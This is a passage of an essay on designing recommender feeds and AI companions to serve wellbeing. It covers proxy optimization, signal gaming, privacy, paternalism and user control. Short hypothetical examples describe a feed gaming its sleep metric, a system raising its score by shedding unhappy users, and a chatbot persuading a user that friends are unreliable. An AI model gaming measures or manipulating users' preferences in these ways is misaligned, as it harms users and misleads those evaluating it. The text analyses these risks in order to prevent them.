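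Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute people care about will eventually push total value below any chosen level, if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, as it does when attributes compete for limited resources and each matters less the more of it there is. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, C and D can't usefully go below zero, so the damage is limited.

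Real feeds may not meet these conditions exactly, and no platform optimizes forever. The result is still a reason to distrust a short list of wellbeing measures as the system gets better at pursuing it. People could move more, sleep better and spend more time with others, but lose the time they had to read or paint.

One remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy leaves out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. They accept that this is difficult in practice, because the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. Mismatch research could help a little by adding attributes that designers might not think of, such as daylight.

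The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. The designer includes the attributes that would add the most value for the resources they use, lets the system optimize briefly, and then chooses again. In the table, those attributes are A and B at the start, and the designer should stop favouring them when all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this method guarantees improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can respond. The method also requires designers to know which attributes currently matter most, so they would still have to ask users regularly about parts of life that the feed doesn't measure.

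### Gaming the signal

Goodhart's law covers several failures, and the mildest is choosing an option that scored well partly by luck. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a feed, and the measured effects on wellbeing reflect true differences and random error in equal parts. The version with the best result will on average be only half as good as it looks. It is still probably better than most of the others, and the team can correct the overestimate by retesting it on new users.

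A more serious failure occurs when someone changes the signal in a way that breaks its link to the outcome. A participant at the workshop on long-term evaluation gave the example of an experiment in which people who are active seven days after joining also tend to be active after 60 days. A team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise activity on day 7 but stop it from predicting activity on day 60.

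There are similar ways around the sleep constraint. The system might learn to suggest later bedtimes to its users, so that the same viewing would no longer count as late. Producers could cut a thriller into two-minute pieces that each appear to displace hardly any sleep. Users who wanted to keep watching could claim to work nights.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Luo and colleagues studied sleep reminders that backfired, even though the platform boosted at most one video per person and a typical user's feed has about 400 a day. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

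Luo and colleagues recommend judging such interventions over a long period and by their effects on the whole system. For example, a platform could withhold the sleep constraint from a random group of users for a year and compare how they and other users sleep and feel. It should also keep at least one measure out of ranking and training, such as a survey that a separate team sends to a random sample. If the platform's estimate of displaced sleep falls while people report being as tired as before, something is wrong with the signal. Sigerson and colleagues add that a surrogate usually works only for the kind of change it was tested on, so a signal validated on ranking changes needs a new test before anyone uses it to judge notifications.

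### Causes outside the system's reach

Most of what determines how well people sleep or whether they feel lonely, such as having a new baby, has nothing to do with an app. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) say that one of the main challenges for designers is attributing changes in wellbeing to particular features of a system. They also point out that wellbeing changes slowly, so an AI system may be updated many times before the effects of any one version appear.

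If a system were scored on its users' average level of wellbeing, it could raise its score by losing unhappy users. Suppose 800 users rate their lives at 7 out of 10 and 200 rate theirs at 4, for an average of 6.4. If 100 of the unhappy users leave, the average rises to 6.7 although nobody is better off.

Crediting the system only for differences it causes solves both problems. New babies arrive equally often in two randomly chosen groups, so comparing the groups cancels out their effect. Researchers must follow everyone they assigned, including those who stop using the app. Short experiments also tend to include too many of a platform's most active users, which matters if those users lose the most sleep.

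Wellbeing changes too slowly to guide each ranking decision, so the feed can rank posts using fast signals such as predicted satisfaction and late-night minutes. Once or twice a year, the designers can use the results of long experiments to check whether those signals still predict wellbeing and to decide where to set the limit.

Sometimes the right response is to change something other than the ranking. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that designers can also change the interface or the organisation around the algorithm. If autoplay keeps people up, turning it off at night might do more than reordering the videos.

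### The privacy cost of sensing sleep and contact

A platform could use a wristband or a phone's motion sensor to detect when someone falls asleep, and their location, microphone or call records to detect whether they see other people. Such data could also reveal an affair, a night job or the start of a depression. Stray and colleagues, in their earlier work on values in recommender systems, describe a direct conflict between privacy and usefulness. Privacy is a reason for a platform not to infer whether someone has a disease, even though early help might be good for them. A wellbeing proxy that works well makes this conflict worse, because its purpose is to infer how people are doing.

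Assistants may learn such things without sensors. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they felt sharing personal information with the model, and the average was 68 out of 100, much higher than for the other signs of attachment in the study. People who discussed emotional topics grew more comfortable relative to those who discussed politics, and the gap more than doubled in a month.

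The simplest remedy is to collect less data. The feed in the example could work without recording when each user sleeps. It needs only the times at which people use the app, which the platform already has, and an estimate of how much late viewing comes out of sleep, which a few thousand paid volunteers could provide. But volunteers may sleep differently from other users, and the estimate would then not apply to everyone else. An assistant may not need access to a user's earlier chats either. Kirk and colleagues gave only some of their models this access, and it made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found them.

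Where a platform does want to monitor sleep across all its users, their phones can add noise before sending anything. Statisticians call this randomised response. Each phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads, it reports truthfully whether its owner lost more than half an hour of sleep to the app last night. On tails, it reports "yes" or "no" at random. If p is the true share of people who lost that much sleep, the share of phones that report "yes" is

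0.5 × p + 0.25

If 30% of phones report "yes", p is 10%. The platform learns how many people are losing sleep but little about any one of them, since a "yes" raises the probability that a particular user lost sleep only from 10% to 25%. If the same phone reports every night, the noise averages out and the protection weakens, so each phone should report only occasionally.

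## When may a system favour wellbeing over what its users choose?

A limit on lost sleep can conflict with what a user wants at the time, as when a man watching videos at 2 a.m. wants to carry on. A similar conflict can arise when a woman turns down invitations because she prefers her chatbot's company. A system that acts against these choices for the user's own good is paternalistic, and whether that is acceptable depends partly on how far the system goes.

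### Five degrees of intervention

| Degree | The man watching at 2 a.m. | The woman who prefers a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Show how long he has been watching | Mention that she has talked to nobody else this week |
| Offer a setting | Let him choose a closing time | Let her limit her daily use |
| Change the default | Close the feed at midnight unless he turns this off | End chats after an hour unless she turns this off |
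| Change the ranking or replies silently | Put less gripping videos first | Make the chatbot gradually less warm |
| Refuse | Lock the app until morning | Decline to keep her company |

The order of the last two is debatable. A silent change leaves every video available, but the man can't object to a change he doesn't know about. If the app locks, he at least knows why and can open another app. A platform has to put some video first, so it can't avoid influencing him. But it can announce that its late-night ranking takes sleep into account and let people switch this off, which turns a silent change into a default.

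Some protective changes take nothing away from users. If a companion app stops using guilt to keep people talking, they can still stay as long as they like. Removing autoplay is similar. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) found that people felt more in control of a TikTok feed and kept better track of time when they had to start each video themselves. Participants preferred dividing the feed into pages, although this had subtler measured effects.

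### Reasons to defer to users

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce them. One of his reasons was that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else. The platform can detect that the man is awake, but not that this is his only free hour of the day. The woman's invitations may come from relatives who belittle her.

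Mill would allow someone to stop a man from stepping onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Most people who watch videos at 2 a.m. know they will be tired, so the bridge is a better comparison for harms that people can't easily notice, such as gradually losing touch with friends. In those cases, telling people about the harm may be enough.

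Overriding people's choices can also take away something they value. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports that when researchers turned off personalisation for some users of a platform, those users spent 35% less time on it, or about 2.5 hours less a month. It concludes that people value personalisation because it saves them from searching. Lower use alone can't establish this, since people would also spend less time on a feed that was simply less tempting.

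Users also have reason to distrust the company that decides. Facebook presented its 2018 ranking change as good for users' wellbeing, but the change also helped its own engagement. An assistant could discourage people from using a rival's product and say this was for their own good. Giving users a setting may not give them real control either. Stray and colleagues, in their work on building values into recommender systems, cite research in which controls that did nothing still made users more satisfied.

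### Reasons not to defer

The man chose to be asleep by midnight, then chose at 2 a.m. to keep watching. A rule of deferring to his choice doesn't settle which of the two counts. The platform also influenced the later choice by selecting videos it predicted he would find hard to stop watching.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether people would restrict their own app use if they could. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day on these at the start. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily limit for each app. The app closed when they reached its limit. Any change to a limit took effect only the next day.

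Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group set one. In the final weeks of the experiment, 78% still had limits tight enough to restrict their use. About 4% permanently opted out. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than people without the feature, or 16% less. On average, members of the group were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

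The researchers also offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 12 minutes a day lower four to six weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that heavy use is partly a habit. Using a model fitted to both results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people would spend 48 minutes a day less on these apps, or 31%, if they had no problems with self-control.

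This is good evidence that many adults want help keeping to their own plans. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a platform just added a setting, because the surveys guided participants through choosing their limits. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper based on the same experiment, notes that people rarely use the limits already built into their phones.

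The limits also raised subjective wellbeing by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A hedonist would need better evidence to support them, but a desire theorist who counts only considered desires could still do so, because people got more of what they wanted for themselves.

The experiment suggests a compromise between a limit that people can dismiss at once and one they can't escape. Some participants could extend a limit only after waiting 2, 5 or 20 minutes. If the man at 2 a.m. has to wait five minutes, he is deciding whether to watch a little later, and the urge may have faded by then. He can still watch if he has a good reason.

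Stronger intervention is easier to justify for children, whom Mill excluded from his principle. Allcott and colleagues point out that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, so they may not want limits even if they would benefit. The experiment included only adults, so it can't test this.

In August 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), teenagers will have daily time limits that they can't turn off, and its apps will block them at night by default. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The settlement also lets teenagers, but not adults, leave Instagram's algorithm altogether (Bell, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*, 2026). Giving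 teenagers this extra choice is odd if they are treated differently because they choose badly, but it makes more sense if the aim is also to limit the company's influence over them.

### Following reflective preferences

A system could avoid much of the conflict between wellbeing and choice by following the preferences people hold on reflection. If a man decides in the afternoon that an app should close at midnight, the app is carrying out his own decision when it closes, whether or not his appetite for novelty evolved.

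In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with 6,488 people. They trained one model to predict which news article each person would actually want to read, and another to predict which one they would ideally want to read. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models recommended different articles.

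40% chose to read the article that matched their ideals, compared with 52% for the other kind. Everyone then had to read the recommended article. People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less (3.52 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.02) but felt better off for having read them (3.91 against 3.20). They were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service.

People who disagree about what wellbeing is will interpret these results differently. If wellbeing is enjoyment, the "ideal" articles were worse for people, at least while they were reading. Feeling better off is also weak evidence of a lasting benefit. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a paternity scandal, and readers may feel that such tips have improved their lives before they have saved any money.

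Reflective preferences are also hard to measure. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a survey in which young adults saw eight posts in a mock feed, then divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. The researchers recorded a gap between behaviour and stated preference when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave it no more than one coin. Someone who wants a tenth of their feed to be low-quality news, and clicks on one such post out of eight, would count as having a gap even though they are getting roughly what they want.

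### Giving people control of the feed

Several newer systems let people describe what they want in ordinary language. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) lets film fans type requests that affect their recommendations. In a test with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, participants felt more in control and more satisfied, and were no less engaged. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) had 15 Bluesky users build whole feeds this way. They found new content and filtered out posts they didn't want, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) found that people's experience depended less on the number of controls than on whether they could check and correct the results.

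The effort of changing settings matters because people forget about them. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, gave 15 people a tool for stating what they wanted to see more or less of on YouTube Shorts. For eight of them, the tool also asked brief questions while they scrolled and kept adjusting the feed automatically. Over ten days, these eight refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, and the other seven 0.14 times. Videos they had asked to see more of made up 49% of their feeds, compared with 20% for the others. The tool made no significant difference to how much people saw of what they wanted to avoid, which arguably matters more to someone trying to stop watching at night.

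These trials were small and short, and they measured control and satisfaction rather than later wellbeing. They do suggest that a menu setting is a poor way to find out what people want, since someone who has never opened the menu hasn't meaningfully chosen the default.

### When the system shapes reflection

A system may affect what its users want on reflection. In the Compass trial, participants mostly stated preferences about topics, such as more history or fewer video games, and seldom mentioned compulsive use or the pace of the feed. Barua and colleagues think questions inside a feed draw people's attention to what is on the screen. The man at 2 a.m. might therefore ask for better videos when going to bed an hour earlier would do him more good.

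Offering control can also change people's judgements. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed people identical posts from a fictional platform and offered half of them a filter for toxic political content. The offer made people more satisfied with the platform. But those who chose the filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who were not offered it.

Feeds can also affect deeper views. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in which moving people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one made their political opinions more conservative. A feed that can do this could plausibly also change how people think they should spend their evenings.

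A system that tries to satisfy people's reflective preferences can succeed by changing those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. For example, a chatbot might score well by convincing a user that friends are tiring and unreliable. She would then sincerely say, on reflection, that she prefers the chatbot.

A developer could ask people about their goals before they start using a system, and again after a few weeks without it. If a user wants more human company only when she is away from a chatbot, that would be a warning sign. But the earlier answer isn't always better, because people also learn from experience, and she might have discovered that she likes solitude. A reasonable test is whether she would still endorse her preference if she knew how the system had influenced it, although the company that benefits from her answer shouldn't be asking.

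Even a preference that passes this test may be dangerous. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should withhold dieting videos from someone who appears to have an eating disorder and wants to see them. That person might still want the videos after careful thought. Refusal seems defensible if there is good evidence that the videos cause serious harm, but the platform would have to infer an illness the person may not have disclosed, and it will sometimes be wrong. The case for refusal is much weaker when someone wants to stay up late once more or spend another evening with a chatbot.

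### People who don't fit the standard

Mismatch research looks for traits that most people share, so it tends to suggest one standard for everyone. Such a standard could be right on average and still be wrong for many people:

- **Shift workers.** For a nurse on nights, 2 a.m. may be a lunch break, and a bright screen at noon may be what costs her sleep.
- **Late chronotypes.** A chronotype is a person's natural tendency to sleep early or late. Someone who sleeps well from 3 to 11 a.m. loses nothing by watching at 2. Such differences aren't a modern fault, since members of one Hadza community were rarely all asleep at once.
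- **Disabled and housebound people.** A step target is useless to many wheelchair users. It could harm someone with chronic fatigue syndrome, whose symptoms can get worse after exertion.
- **People whose community is online.** A measure of time spent with others in person would miss the friends of a gay teenager in a hostile village, or of someone with a rare disease.
- **People with other norms of sociability.** In a crowded family home, time alone may be what someone lacks. During Ramadan, many Muslims get up before dawn to eat, and an app could mistake this for insomnia.

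People also differ in how much help they need. Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control adds less than 10 minutes a day to social media use for 22% of their participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The same limit for everyone would be pointless for some people and too loose for others.

A personal baseline would solve part of the problem. An app could count use after each person's chosen bedtime instead of all use after midnight, or it could compare this week's sleep with their usual sleep. The nurse and the late sleeper would then get sensible results. But a worker whose shifts change every week has no usual bedtime, and a new user has no history, so the app would need to ask them.

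Baselines also make long-standing problems look normal. If a man has slept five hours a night since he was a student, another year of it won't show up as a change. Asking about his goals as well as his habits would help, unless he has come to believe he needs only five hours.

Opt-outs protect people who know that a standard doesn't suit them. Users should be able to opt out of each measure separately and without explanation, since nobody should have to disclose a disability to turn off an app's prompts to walk. But people may opt out just when they most need the limit. Delaying opt-outs until the next day, as in the experiment on screen time, deals with impulsive ones, but a nurse whose shift changed that afternoon would need a quicker exception.

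Opt-outs are also little use to people who don't know that a measure is harming them, and a platform that looks only at averages may not notice either. Suppose that a new default raises wellbeing by 0.02 standard deviations for 90% of users and lowers it by 0.10 for the rest. The average change is

0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.10 = +0.008

so the default would look like a small success while making one user in ten clearly worse off. To find them, the platform would have to report results separately for groups such as night workers and disabled people, using volunteers who are willing to say that they belong to one.
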